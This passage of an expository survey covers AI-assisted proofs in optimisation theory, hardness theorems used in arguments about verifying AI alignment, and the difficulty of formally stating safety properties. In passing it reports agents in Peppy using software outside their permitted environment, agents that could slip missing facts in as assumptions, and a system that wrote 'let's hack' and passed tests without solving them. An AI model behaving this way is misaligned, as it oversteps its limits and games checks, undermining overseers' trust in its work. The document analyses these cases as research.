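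A model that works directly in Lean gets immediate feedback on such errors. A Google DeepMind agent working this way found the proof presented in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (2026), and the human authors then wrote a readable version. The theorem again concerns problems where one side minimises and the other maximises.

### Turning computed bounds into theorems

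Turning the decimals from performance estimation into formulas that hold for every number of steps used to take experts a great deal of work. Suh, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Peppy*, give this job to AI agents in five stages. The agents

1. write code for the performance estimation problem,
2. solve it for a fixed number of steps and guess formulas for the weights on the inequalities,
3. group the weighted inequalities into a quantity that never increases from step to step,
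4. simplify that quantity, and
5. fill in the remaining formulas and check the result with computer algebra.

The final check is simpler than a full Lean proof because it only has to confirm that some algebraic identities hold and that certain coefficients are positive.

Suh and colleagues tested Peppy on five algorithms with known worst-case rates, one of them in two versions, and ran it five times in each of the six settings. All 30 runs produced a valid proof. A run took about 40 to 60 minutes on average, depending on the algorithm, and generated 10 to 16 million tokens (fragments of text). In three runs, the agents broke the rules by using software outside the permitted environment, but only after they had found a correct proof. The agents were told not to look anything up, but nobody can stop a model from using a result it saw in training, so the perfect score is little evidence of how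 Peppy would do on unsolved problems.

Peppy also proved several open conjectures, including some about Nesterov's method that Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur had made from numerical evidence about a decade earlier. For the version of the method given in the previous section, the error after k steps is at most

2LR²/((k+2)(k+3)),

and some convex loss reaches this value exactly. The agents received the conjectured formula and had to prove it. People then edited the proofs heavily to make them readable. For L = R = 1 and k = 100, the new guarantee is 0.000190, compared with 0.000196 from the textbook bound. The theorem closes the question of Nesterov's worst case, but for anyone running the method it improves the guarantee by only about 3%.

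AutoOPT, by Kim and colleagues, also designs the algorithm. A researcher describes a class of losses and a goal, and an agent writes and runs code that searches for the step sizes with the best worst-case performance. A language model then looks for formulas that match the numerical results and drafts a proof. Another stage formalises the proof in Lean, and people confirm that the formal statement is the intended one before they interpret the result and write it up.

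One of the two new results is a method for making the gradient small on a convex, L-smooth loss. This is a useful goal because a user can measure the gradient, while the error in the loss depends on an unknown minimum. The search found step sizes for runs of 1 to 25 steps, although the software certified only the first five sets as globally optimal. From these numbers the model found a method with the guarantee

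‖∇f(x_N)‖² ≤ ϖ⁴L²R²/(N+1)⁴,

where ϖ ≈ 2.622 is the lemniscate constant, a number from the geometry of a figure-eight curve. No method can improve on the fourth power, and the constant, about 47, is roughly 1.35 times better than the previous one. The other result gives explicit formulas for a method that researchers knew only numerically. It applies to losses that curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

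Lean has checked the main convergence theorems for both methods. Kim and colleagues did the agent work on a laptop with a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription, so the work cost little. Two successful case studies do not show how often the system would fail on a new problem. Kim and colleagues also argue that proofs of new results are no longer scarce, and that authors should hold back correct results that are not interesting enough.

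### Checking published proofs

The systems described so far look for new theorems. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) instead uses AI agents to rebuild published algorithms and their convergence proofs in Lean. The algorithms are stochastic, meaning they use random samples of the data, as real training does.

Published proofs of this kind leave out many steps. They typically assume that the noise in the gradient averages to zero at any point fixed in advance, then apply this assumption at the algorithm's current point, which depends on earlier random samples. This is valid only if the new sample is independent of the earlier ones, so a Lean version has to describe how the algorithm draws its samples and then prove that the assumption applies at the current point.

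An agent can complete a proof illegitimately by adding the missing fact as an assumption, and Lean would accept the result. In ProofLoom, a separate agent called Judge compares every change in the formal statement with the original paper. Wang and colleagues tested the system with and without Judge on 43 points where a formalisation had stalled. The full system found the problem and a faithful repair in 33 cases, made partial progress in nine, and proposed a wrong repair in one. Without Judge, it proposed six wrong repairs. However, Judge is itself a language model, and Wang and colleagues warn that its repeated errors could shift a theorem away from its source.

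ProofLoom had up to 48 hours to formalise each of 15 textbook and research algorithms. Its results averaged 6.3 and 6.4 out of 7 in a rating that combined human and AI reviews, while the best of six rival systems averaged 4.9 and 5.0. A score of 6 allows minor restrictions or a few hidden assumptions, so some formalisations did not fully match their sources. The project has now covered 33 algorithms in 490,693 lines of Lean.

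It also exposed 28 errors or gaps in published work. One concerns sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which tries to train networks whose loss stays low when their parameters change slightly. A theorem about how well such networks handle new data assumes that random parameter changes of size ρ do not lower the average loss, but its proof uses this assumption for a smaller size, σ. Wang and colleagues give an example where the loss starts at 0.4 and averages about 0.473 after changes of size ρ but 0.382 after changes of size σ, so the assumption holds for ρ and fails for σ. The repaired theorem assumes the property for σ.

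ProofLoom's 33 algorithms include MARS, a method for training large models, and the variant of Adam that Reddi and colleagues proposed in 2018. These formalisations make existing theorems more trustworthy but do not extend them to more cases.

### Theorems about networks, Adam and Muon

*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) gives the broadest recent guarantee for neural networks. The guarantee covers gradient descent on networks of any depth and width, from any starting point and with any data, for many common types of network and loss function. For a network with D layers and a suitable learning rate, the smallest squared gradient norm over T steps is at most a constant times 1/T^(1/D).

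This rate is very slow for deep networks. Halving the bound requires multiplying T by 2^D, which is 4 for two layers and about 1,000 for ten. Like the standard guarantee for non-convex losses, the theorem bounds the gradient, not the loss. The authors used AI to help formulate claims and to write and check proofs, but they do not credit it with finding the theorem.

AI contributed more clearly to *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026), which studies a non-convex loss with sharp corners. One of its authors had results from 2021 about the loss averaged over unlimited data, and the team tried to show that its good properties carry over to a finite sample. After failing, they conjectured the opposite, that the loss on the sample can have false minima. Experiments supported this, and ChatGPT suggested looking for the false minima in a thin shell whose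 width shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Separate copies of the model then drafted and checked the argument. The false minima are a potential problem for any optimiser, because they are a property of the loss itself.

The main new theorem about Adam in 2026 is another proof that it can fail. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, removed the condition β₁ < √β₂ from the earlier counterexample. They consider one parameter between −1 and 1 and a repeating cycle of three linear losses with slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1. The slopes sum to δ, which is positive, so the best fixed choice is −1. If the learning rate shrinks slowly towards zero, then for any fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1 there is a δ small enough that Adam goes to +1 instead.

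The cause is easiest to see when β₁ and β₂ are both zero, because Adam then divides each slope by its own size, and only the shrinking learning rate changes the length of its steps. In each cycle it takes one step left and two steps right, even though the slope that causes the left step is larger than the other two combined. Averaging over more slopes weakens this effect but never removes it.

The example can become very weak, though. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. With those values, Heilman and Mohanty's formulas give the wrong direction only if δ is below about 0.0027. Adam's average loss would then exceed the best possible by less than 0.002 per step, on losses that range from about −2 to 2. This example alone gives an engineer little reason to stop using Adam. The theorem also extends to AdamW, a common variant, and to Muon. Heilman and Mohanty say only that ChatGPT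 5.5 "assisted in the preparation" of the manuscript.

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats the parameters of each layer as a matrix and makes the update about equally large in every direction. Here the models contributed more. The authors of two papers credit them with core ideas:

- *On MUON optimization* (2026), which covers both failures to converge and the approximations used in real implementations, attributes the main ideas of ten proofs to GPT-5.5 Pro or GPT-5.6 Pro. The models also suggested the ideas behind eight of the statements.
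- *Optimal higher order convergence rates for the MUON optimizer* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with the core ideas for the proofs of one theorem and three lemmas.

AI tools found these results about Muon, an optimiser in current use. But because of Heilman and Mohanty's counterexample, any proof that Muon converges with fixed settings must assume something that excludes losses like theirs.

### How the assumptions compare with real training

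GPT-3's training differed from the setting of these theorems in several ways. Its loss was not convex, each step used one batch of data, and the aim was a low loss on new text. OpenAI also limited the size of the gradient and gradually lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak.

| Result | Loss | Algorithm | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Convex and smooth | Gradient descent | The loss curve is convex |
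| Jang and Ryu | Convex and smooth | Nesterov's method | The parameters settle on one minimum |
| Kerger | Convex, corners allowed | Any deterministic method without gradients | A minimum number of loss values |
| Suh and colleagues | Convex and smooth | Nesterov's method | The exact worst-case error |
| Kim and colleagues | Convex and smooth | A new method | A small gradient |
| Heilman and Mohanty | Linear, one parameter | Adam, AdamW, Muon | A case of failure |
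| GPT-3's training | Not convex | Adam on batches | No theorem; the aim was low loss on new text |

The first five results, all AI-found or AI-assisted, assume a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. Four of them also assume exact gradients, and the other, Kerger's, assumes exact loss values. Theory also lags behind practice for Adam. Developers have used it to train the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, but *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) describes the optimiser's practical behaviour as still "poorly understood".

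A theorem can still help an engineer when its assumptions hold only roughly. Zhang and colleagues use their convergence result to suggest raising β₂ when Adam performs badly, with a larger increase for smaller batches, and then trying values of β₁ below √β₂. Their theorem does not give the right β₂ for a particular language model, so the engineer still has to find it through training runs.

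## What hardness theorems rule out, and what they leave open

Hardness theorems show that no prover, however capable, can answer every question of a certain kind, or that none can do so quickly. Several papers from 2026 use these theorems to argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. The classical theorems are correct, but they are too narrow to support this conclusion.

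### Hard problems and undecidable problems

In complexity theory, a problem is a family of questions, called instances. "Can this network's output reach 1?" is a problem with one instance for every network, and an algorithm solves it only if it answers every instance correctly. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's length n, such as n² or n³.

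Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, (A or B) and (not A or not B) is true when A is true and B is false. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 10³⁰. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check efficiently, such as a setting that makes the formula true. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete even when each bracket contains only three variables, a version called 3SAT. Researchers generally assume that P ≠ NP, which means that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithm.

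No algorithm, however slow, can solve every case of an undecidable problem. The standard example is deciding whether a program ever halts. If a checker always answered this correctly, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and halts if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker exists.

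In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of the halting problem to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem is that if some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property. One such property is never outputting the password. For any program M, we can build a new program that runs M with its output hidden, then outputs the password if M halts. The new program is safe exactly when M never halts, so a checker for safety would also solve the halting problem.

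### Training three nodes

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden nodes that feed one output node. Each node outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Each training example has n yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no label. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether any weights and thresholds make the network match every label. If P ≠ NP, no efficient training algorithm finds a perfect fit whenever one exists, even for this tiny network.

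The theorem depends on the limit of three nodes. If the network may have one hidden node for each example labelled "yes", a perfect fit is easy to write down, provided that no example appears with both labels. Each hidden node switches on for exactly one of those examples, and the output node switches on when any hidden node does. This network only memorises its data, but it shows that fitting a large network can be easy even when fitting a small one is hard.

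### A formula inside a ReLU network

A similar theorem applies to checking a network after training. In a ReLU network, each hidden node computes a weighted sum and replaces negative values with zero. Given such a network, linear inequalities that describe the allowed inputs, and others that describe the unsafe outputs, the checker has to determine whether any allowed input leads to an unsafe output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated that this problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

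The construction turns a formula into a network. For the formula (A or B) and (not A or not B), the network has inputs a and b between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The term ReLU(1 − a − b) penalizes breaking "A or B". It equals 1 when both inputs are 0, and 0 when either is 1. The penalty for breaking "not A or not B" is ReLU(a + b − 1), which equals 1 when both inputs are 1.

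The inputs a = b = ½ incur no penalty, although they are neither true nor false. The network therefore also needs a reward for inputs at the ends of the range. ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) is the distance of a from ½, and it reaches ½ only when a is exactly 0 or 1. The output y is the rewards for a and b minus the two penalties:

| a | b | Rewards | Penalties | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
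| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The output y never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 exactly when a and b are true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. Proving that y stays below 1 for all allowed inputs therefore proves that the formula has no solution. A formula with n variables and m brackets needs 2n + m hidden nodes in a single layer, so an efficient checker for all ReLU networks would solve 3SAT efficiently. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1.

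Verifying a ReLU network becomes easy if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit. Once we specify which nodes are on, the network is linear, and standard software for linear inequalities can check it quickly. Ten nodes have 1,024 on-off patterns, so the software can try them all, but 300 nodes have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try.

### Transformers that can count very high

Large language models are transformers, networks in which an attention mechanism lets each position in a text use information from other positions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified type, the unique-hard-attention transformer, which reads a string of any length and either accepts or rejects it. Each position takes information only from the position with the highest score, whereas an ordinary transformer takes a weighted average across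 positions.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that determining whether such a transformer accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is determining whether two of them accept the same strings. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the length of the input, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. Mathematicians have proved that these complete problems have no efficient algorithm, so the theorem doesn't rely on P ≠ NP.

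The problem is hard because even the shortest string a small transformer accepts can be very long. Suppose a transformer accepts only strings that list the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111. It only has to compare each number with the one before, but the shortest string it accepts contains 16 numbers. A more elaborate version, whose size grows only as a power of n, accepts no string shorter than 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. If accepting a string represented unsafe behaviour, no feasible amount of testing would find an example.

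A deployed language model differs from this in at least two ways. It uses weighted averages, and it accepts only texts up to a maximum length. Because of this limit, a search through all possible texts would end, but a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 words.

Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can find certain behaviours hidden in a network.

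### The argument that nobody can verify alignment

Two papers from 2026 move from theorems like these to a conclusion about AI. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, published in June, argues that no system can be both fully general and verifiably safe. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, published in November, cites the theorems about ReLU networks and transformers as part of a wider case against treating alignment as a solvable problem. Their shared reasoning runs roughly as follows:

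1. Whether a system is aligned depends on how it would behave on every input it could receive.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI system can carry out any computation, so theorems about general programs apply to it.
3. No algorithm can determine such a property for every general program. For finite systems an algorithm exists, but it can be impossibly slow.
4. Verification requires an algorithm that works for every system, always reaches an answer, and is never wrong.
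5. Nobody can therefore verify alignment.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), another November paper, proves several limits of this kind but rejects the pessimistic conclusion. It considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run.

The claim that alignment depends on behaviour is reasonable, but developers can sometimes enforce a stricter rule about the program's text. For example, whether a program will ever open a network connection is undecidable, but if the language only allows this through a specific instruction, developers can easily check for that instruction and reject any program that contains it. It is much less clear what rule about a neural network's parameters could stand in for alignment. Großmann also doubts that alignment has a definite meaning, because people's values conflict and change.

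An AI system is not literally a general program, because every real machine has finite memory. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle any property of a fixed finite system, but points out that the search may be infeasible. Pérez-Acle quantifies the difficulty. If programs may run for at most T steps, any gatekeeper that is always right must run for close to T steps on some short program. As in the halting problem, this program runs the gatekeeper on its own code, then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. A gatekeeper that answers well before T steps leaves the program time to do this, and so is wrong about it. A machine with m bits of memory can go through 2ᵐ states before it repeats one, so T can be enormous.

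Gumbau Mezquita's other reply is that a safety guarantee must hold for all possible finite systems, and that whether it does is undecidable by a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot. A developer who deploys one system does not need such a broad guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita argues that one is needed when a system can rewrite itself, and claims that no algorithm can determine whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next change.

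The proof doesn't establish this claim, because it shows only that no algorithm can determine, for an arbitrary system, whether a change leaves its safety status the same. Part of the difficulty is working out whether the system was safe before the change. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the change removes every output except the one for input 0. If we know that the program is safe, we know that the change will make it unsafe, so the prediction is trivial. Some other rules for changing programs do make the prediction undecidable, but Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem may not apply if the system can make only a small set of permitted changes.

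The weakest step is requiring an algorithm that works on every system, because an undecidable problem can have many easy instances, such as a program that prints one word and stops. A proof can also use a system's structure to cover cases that nobody has tested. The theorem about gradient descent on a bowl, for example, covers infinitely many starting points without testing any of them. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier can inspect only finitely many behaviours, so a system could always misbehave somewhere else. This is true of a verifier that can only run the system, but not of one that can use such a proof.

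A few individual programs are hard to prove safe, though. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so nobody can certify it without proving the conjecture, which is still an open problem.

### Worst cases and typical cases

All these theorems concern the worst instance of a problem, as Großmann notes, and a trained network might be nothing like the worst instance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden action. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".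 A separate simulation tested eight gatekeepers, each on a program written to defeat it, and only the gatekeeper that used its whole time budget classified its program correctly.

Random programs are a poor stand-in for trained networks, so tests on real networks are more relevant. Katz and colleagues checked 45 networks built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU nodes. They proved several properties, including that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their program did not have to try all 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns of active and inactive nodes, because it could ignore many of the nodes during the search. So NP-completeness doesn't prevent useful proofs about particular networks. But these networks are tiny compared with a language model, so we can't infer much from them about how the difficulty grows with size. Training might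 also reward a network for getting past a checker, which could push it towards cases that are hard to check.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that impossibility results proved for perfect safety still hold, under general conditions, when a small amount of error is allowed. If so, adopting a looser standard would not avoid them. The objection about typical cases would remain, because the results would still concern the worst case.

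### Systems designed for checking

Engineers can also choose which systems to build. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, argues that the halting problem doesn't require them to verify software in general, because they can design their own software so that its safety is provable. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument. It proposes building AI only from machines that are guaranteed to halt, which an exhaustive check can in principle cover. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this doesn't resolve how much computation the check would take, or the problem of covering all possible finite systems. The first objection is serious, but the second matters only if somebody needs a guarantee for all those systems at once.

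Some ordinary software already works this way. Pérez-Acle cites eBPF, a system that lets users add small programs to the core of an operating system. It admits a program only if it can prove the program safe, so programmers have to write code it can analyze. Another example is proof-carrying code, where each program comes with a proof that it is safe. Finding the proof may be hard, but the receiving computer only has to check it.

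Whether this reply works for AI depends on which part of the system people want to verify. Engineers can write a compression library in a way that makes it easier to prove correct, but they don't write a neural network's parameters, and a network chosen because it is easy to check might perform worse. Omohundro's proposals focus on the software and hardware around an AI system, and on checking the designs that an untrusted AI produces. A proof that a network cannot reach the internet would be valuable, but it would not show that the network is aligned.

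### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives a correct yes-or-no answer. It allows one that is never wrong but sometimes answers "unknown". Users can refuse to run anything the checker doesn't approve. Many methods for checking neural networks work this way, including those that compute bounds on a network's outputs.

A sound checker will fail to approve some safe systems. Pérez-Acle proves this is unavoidable with a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound checker can never approve this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

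A crude checker also rejects useful programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on machines with only a few states, where exact answers are available. A simple rule rejected every machine that contained the forbidden action, even in a part that never ran. It approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden. It doesn't need to recognise every safe program. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether such a list can include the AI systems that people want to use. A conclusion close to Großmann's more careful wording still holds after these replies: there is little prospect of a general procedure that certifies alignment under open-ended conditions.

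### Training that is hard in theory and easy in practice

Hardness theorems also apply to training, yet engineers routinely train large networks successfully. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies this contrast in a model simple enough for exact proofs.

Parity is an example of a hard task. The parity of some bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each example's label is the parity of a hidden subset of its input bits, and training has to discover the subset. A guess at any wrong subset, even one off by a single bit, gives the right label on exactly half of all inputs, so the average error doesn't indicate which wrong guess is closer. Michael Kearns proved that no efficient method can learn every parity if it uses only approximate averages over the data. Gradient descent on a full dataset is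 such a method, because its gradients are averages. ReLU networks can represent every parity, so gradient descent cannot efficiently learn everything that these networks can represent.

Kearns's theorem limits a type of method, and other methods can do better. With exact labels, each example is a linear equation about the hidden subset, and a computer can find the subset by solving a system of roughly n equations.

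Furman and colleagues use a tree tensor network, in which each node combines the outputs of the nodes below it using a trainable function that is linear in each input separately. The product xy is such a function, since it is linear in x when y is fixed and in y when x is fixed. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the bits 0 and 1, a single node can compute any logical operation on two bits. A tree can then compute any formula that uses each variable once, including parity. The loss is the squared error averaged over all possible inputs, and the theorems assume that some parameter setting fits the target exactly.

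Lean has checked the two main theorems:

- Every local minimum that has minimum norm is a global minimum, with a loss of zero. A point has minimum norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared parameters.
- Wherever the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its global minimum, at least one node lacks full rank. This means that the node uses fewer dimensions than it has available on one of its connections.

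The earlier example (w₁w₂ − 1)² is the loss of a chain of two nodes, one of the simplest trees. Its only point with zero gradient and positive loss is (0, 0), where both nodes output zero. This point isn't a local minimum.

The theorems hold for every target that the tree can fit, including parity, so false minima of this kind cannot be what makes parity hard to learn in this model. Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat regions may be responsible. In the chain of two nodes, moving both parameters from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.02, but in a chain of ten, where the loss is (w₁w₂⋯w₁₀ − 1)², the same move in every parameter lowers it by only about 0.0000000002.

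Parity has a similar flat region. Furman and colleagues examine the point where the network gives both answers equal weight on every input. At a small distance r from this point, the loss for n input bits can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 32 input bits the exponent is 17, so there is almost no slope to follow. They have not proved that gradient descent gets stuck there.

These results are a reason not to conclude that training will be fast just because a loss provably has no false minima, or that it will fail on the targets people care about just because some targets are provably hard. But the model is far from a language model, and Furman and colleagues show that false minima can return if the assumptions are relaxed carelessly. They also leave open which property of real data makes training easy.

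### What better AI provers could change

An AI prover is a program, so Rice's theorem applies to it, and no future prover will settle the safety of every program. A better prover can still settle more individual cases. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers, so somebody could write a program that tests the inequality number by number and misbehaves if it finds a counterexample. Nobody could have certified that program as safe before November 2026, but the proof of the hypothesis now shows that it will never misbehave.

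Unless P = NP, even a better prover can't quickly check every ReLU network. An unsafe input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but a proof that no unsafe input exists may have to be very long. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, every proof system leaves some true guarantees about ReLU networks without a short proof. Where a short proof exists, a better prover may find it sooner, for example by identifying which nodes it can ignore.

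The theorem about transformers holds whether or not P ≠ NP. Provers could help identify restricted transformers that are easier to check. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types that cannot hold such large counters, and have already proved a lower upper bound on the difficulty of checking one restricted type.

If P ≠ NP, Blum and Rivest's theorem will continue to rule out an efficient method for fitting a three-node neural network to every dataset. Kearns's theorem will continue to rule out an efficient method for learning every parity function from averages over the data. Provers could instead look for conditions on the data under which training provably succeeds, and people would then have to measure whether real data meet those conditions.

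Proof assistants can also check hardness proofs. Sälzer and Lange describe two flaws in the Reluplex paper's proof, both of which a proof assistant would have rejected. An extended version of the paper corrected only one of them. A proof assistant would also reject Gumbau Mezquita's claim about systems that rewrite themselves, because the example in Gumbau Mezquita's paper contradicts it.

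## Stating a safety property that can be proved

Before a prover can work on a safety property, somebody has to state the property in terms with exact meanings. This takes one line for some properties, but nobody has managed it for others. The five below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to state.

1. A network's output stays within a given range.
2. A controller never brings the machine it runs into a forbidden state.
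3. A model stays as accurate on new data as it was in testing.
4. A model does not deceive people, or seek reward for its own sake.
5. A model does no serious harm.

The properties are ordered by how hard they are to state, not how hard they are to prove. Checking the first is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

### Properties that fit in a formula

Suppose a network recommends a dose of a drug and must never recommend more than 10 units. If f is the trained network and X is the set of inputs it might receive, the property is

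0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10 for every x in X.

Every symbol here refers to something on a computer. The parameters determine f, and inequalities such as "weight between 40 and 120 kg" determine X. Someone who knows nothing about medicine can therefore check whether the formula is true, but for the same reason, its truth doesn't show that 10 units is a safe dose.

The second property also needs a description of the machine. Take a water tank that overflows if the level goes above 10 metres. Each minute the inflow raises the level by up to 1 metre. The controller drains 2 metres if the level is 8 or more, and nothing otherwise. If hₜ is the level after t minutes, wₜ the inflow and d(hₜ) the amount drained, then

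hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + wₜ − d(hₜ), where 0 ≤ wₜ ≤ 1,

and the safety property is

hₜ ≤ 10 for every t and every possible sequence of inflows.

No test could cover every sequence, but a proof is short. Suppose the level is at most 9 metres. If it is below 8, it rises by at most 1 and stays below 9. If it is between 8 and 9, the controller drains 2 metres while at most 1 flows in, so the level falls. A level that starts at or below 9 metres therefore never goes above 9. Many controller proofs work this way. The prover looks for a set of states that contains every starting state and no forbidden one, then shows that the system can't leave it.

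The proof depends on the inflow limit. If a storm adds 3 metres in one minute, a tank at 7.9 metres reaches 10.9 and overflows. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to a tank without such storms.

The third property involves probability:

P(f(x) = y) ≥ 0.95 for an example (x, y) drawn from D.

Here D is a distribution, which gives the probability of every example the model might be given. Nobody can write down D for next year's photographs or questions, but statisticians can estimate a model's accuracy on D from samples. If a network classifies 97% of 10,000 independent samples from D correctly, they can be 99.9% confident that its accuracy on D is above 95%. This bound applies to new data only if they also come from D.

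*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles without a failure. The result may stop applying if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Even without such a change, a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing the test, and at 95% confidence the test only rules out failure rates above about three per million miles.

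### Deception and reward-seeking

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) describes dishonesty as asserting something contrary to what the system internally "believes". As a formula, honesty would then be

A(c, p) ⇒ B(c, p) for every context c and statement p,

where A means that the model asserts p and B means that it believes p. The formula looks as exact as the one about doses, but neither A nor B has a definition in terms of the network's parameters. For A, somebody would have to settle whether a joke or a line spoken by a character in a story counts as an assertion.

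B is harder to define exactly. Researchers can sometimes infer from a network's internal activity what it treats as true, so a prover could replace B with the output of a detector that reads this activity. The formula would then be exact, but it would describe the detector's output rather than the model's beliefs. If the detector reported "believed" for whatever the model was about to say, the theorem would hold even for a model that lies. Dalrymple and colleagues see the same difficulty in requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful.

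Even with a perfect B, the formula would still allow a model to mislead people with true statements. For example, an assistant selling a used car might mention the new engine and leave out the worn brakes. To exclude this, the formula would have to cover what the buyer comes to believe, which requires a model of the buyer.

Whether a model seeks reward for its own sake depends on its motive, which is sometimes visible in what it writes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute cites a system that wrote "let's hack" and then passed its tests without solving the intended problems. But when good work is the best way to earn reward, a model motivated by reward and a model motivated to do the task well may produce the same code, and in those cases no formula about their outputs can distinguish them.

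A formula could instead compare hypothetical cases. Let π(c, r) be what the model does in situation c after being told that its grader rewards r. One attempt is

π(c, r) = π(c, r′) for every c, r and r′.

This property is precise but the wrong one to prove. A conscientious model would violate it by using the grading rule as evidence of what users want. A reward-seeking model could satisfy it by ignoring what it is told about the grader and relying on what earned reward in training.

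### Harm

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, suggests comparing a system's effects with those of doing nothing. If H is the set of harmful outcomes, the property would be

P(H if the system acts) − P(H if it does nothing) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number that people have agreed to accept. A prover would need a definition of H and a way to calculate the probabilities.

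Suppose 10% of patients with some disease die without treatment. A drug saves all of them but kills 2% of patients, who would otherwise have lived. The difference in death rates is −8 percentage points, so the drug satisfies the formula. Many doctors would approve it too, but someone who reads "do no harm" as a promise to each patient would not. Harm has many such edge cases. The Singapore AI Safety Institute calls disagreement about how AI should behave fundamentally unsolvable, though it notes that people accept procedures such as voting to settle disputes.

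The probability of harm is also hard to specify, because whether advice does harm can depend on who receives it and what they do next. People can also split some harmful tasks into steps that are each harmless, so a checker that examined one answer at a time would approve every step.

If a developer instead used a measurable proxy, such as the number of complaints, a model trained to reduce it could succeed either by giving better advice or by talking people out of complaining. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system optimises strongly. They also want specifications that a system can fully satisfy, such as "at most one complaint per million users" instead of "as few complaints as possible", so that the pressure to optimise eventually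 stops.

Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't remove the problem. Someone who always takes the coast road may like the view or dislike the traffic inland, and watching more of these trips won't show which. For most kinds of data, several different sets of preferences fit equally well, even with unlimited data.

A safety property is sometimes easier to state for a whole system than for one component. Nobody has a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", but "the car does not hit anyone" can be stated in terms of positions and speeds. This works because a collision is a physical event, whereas deception has no comparable physical description.

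### Two motors and somebody else's server

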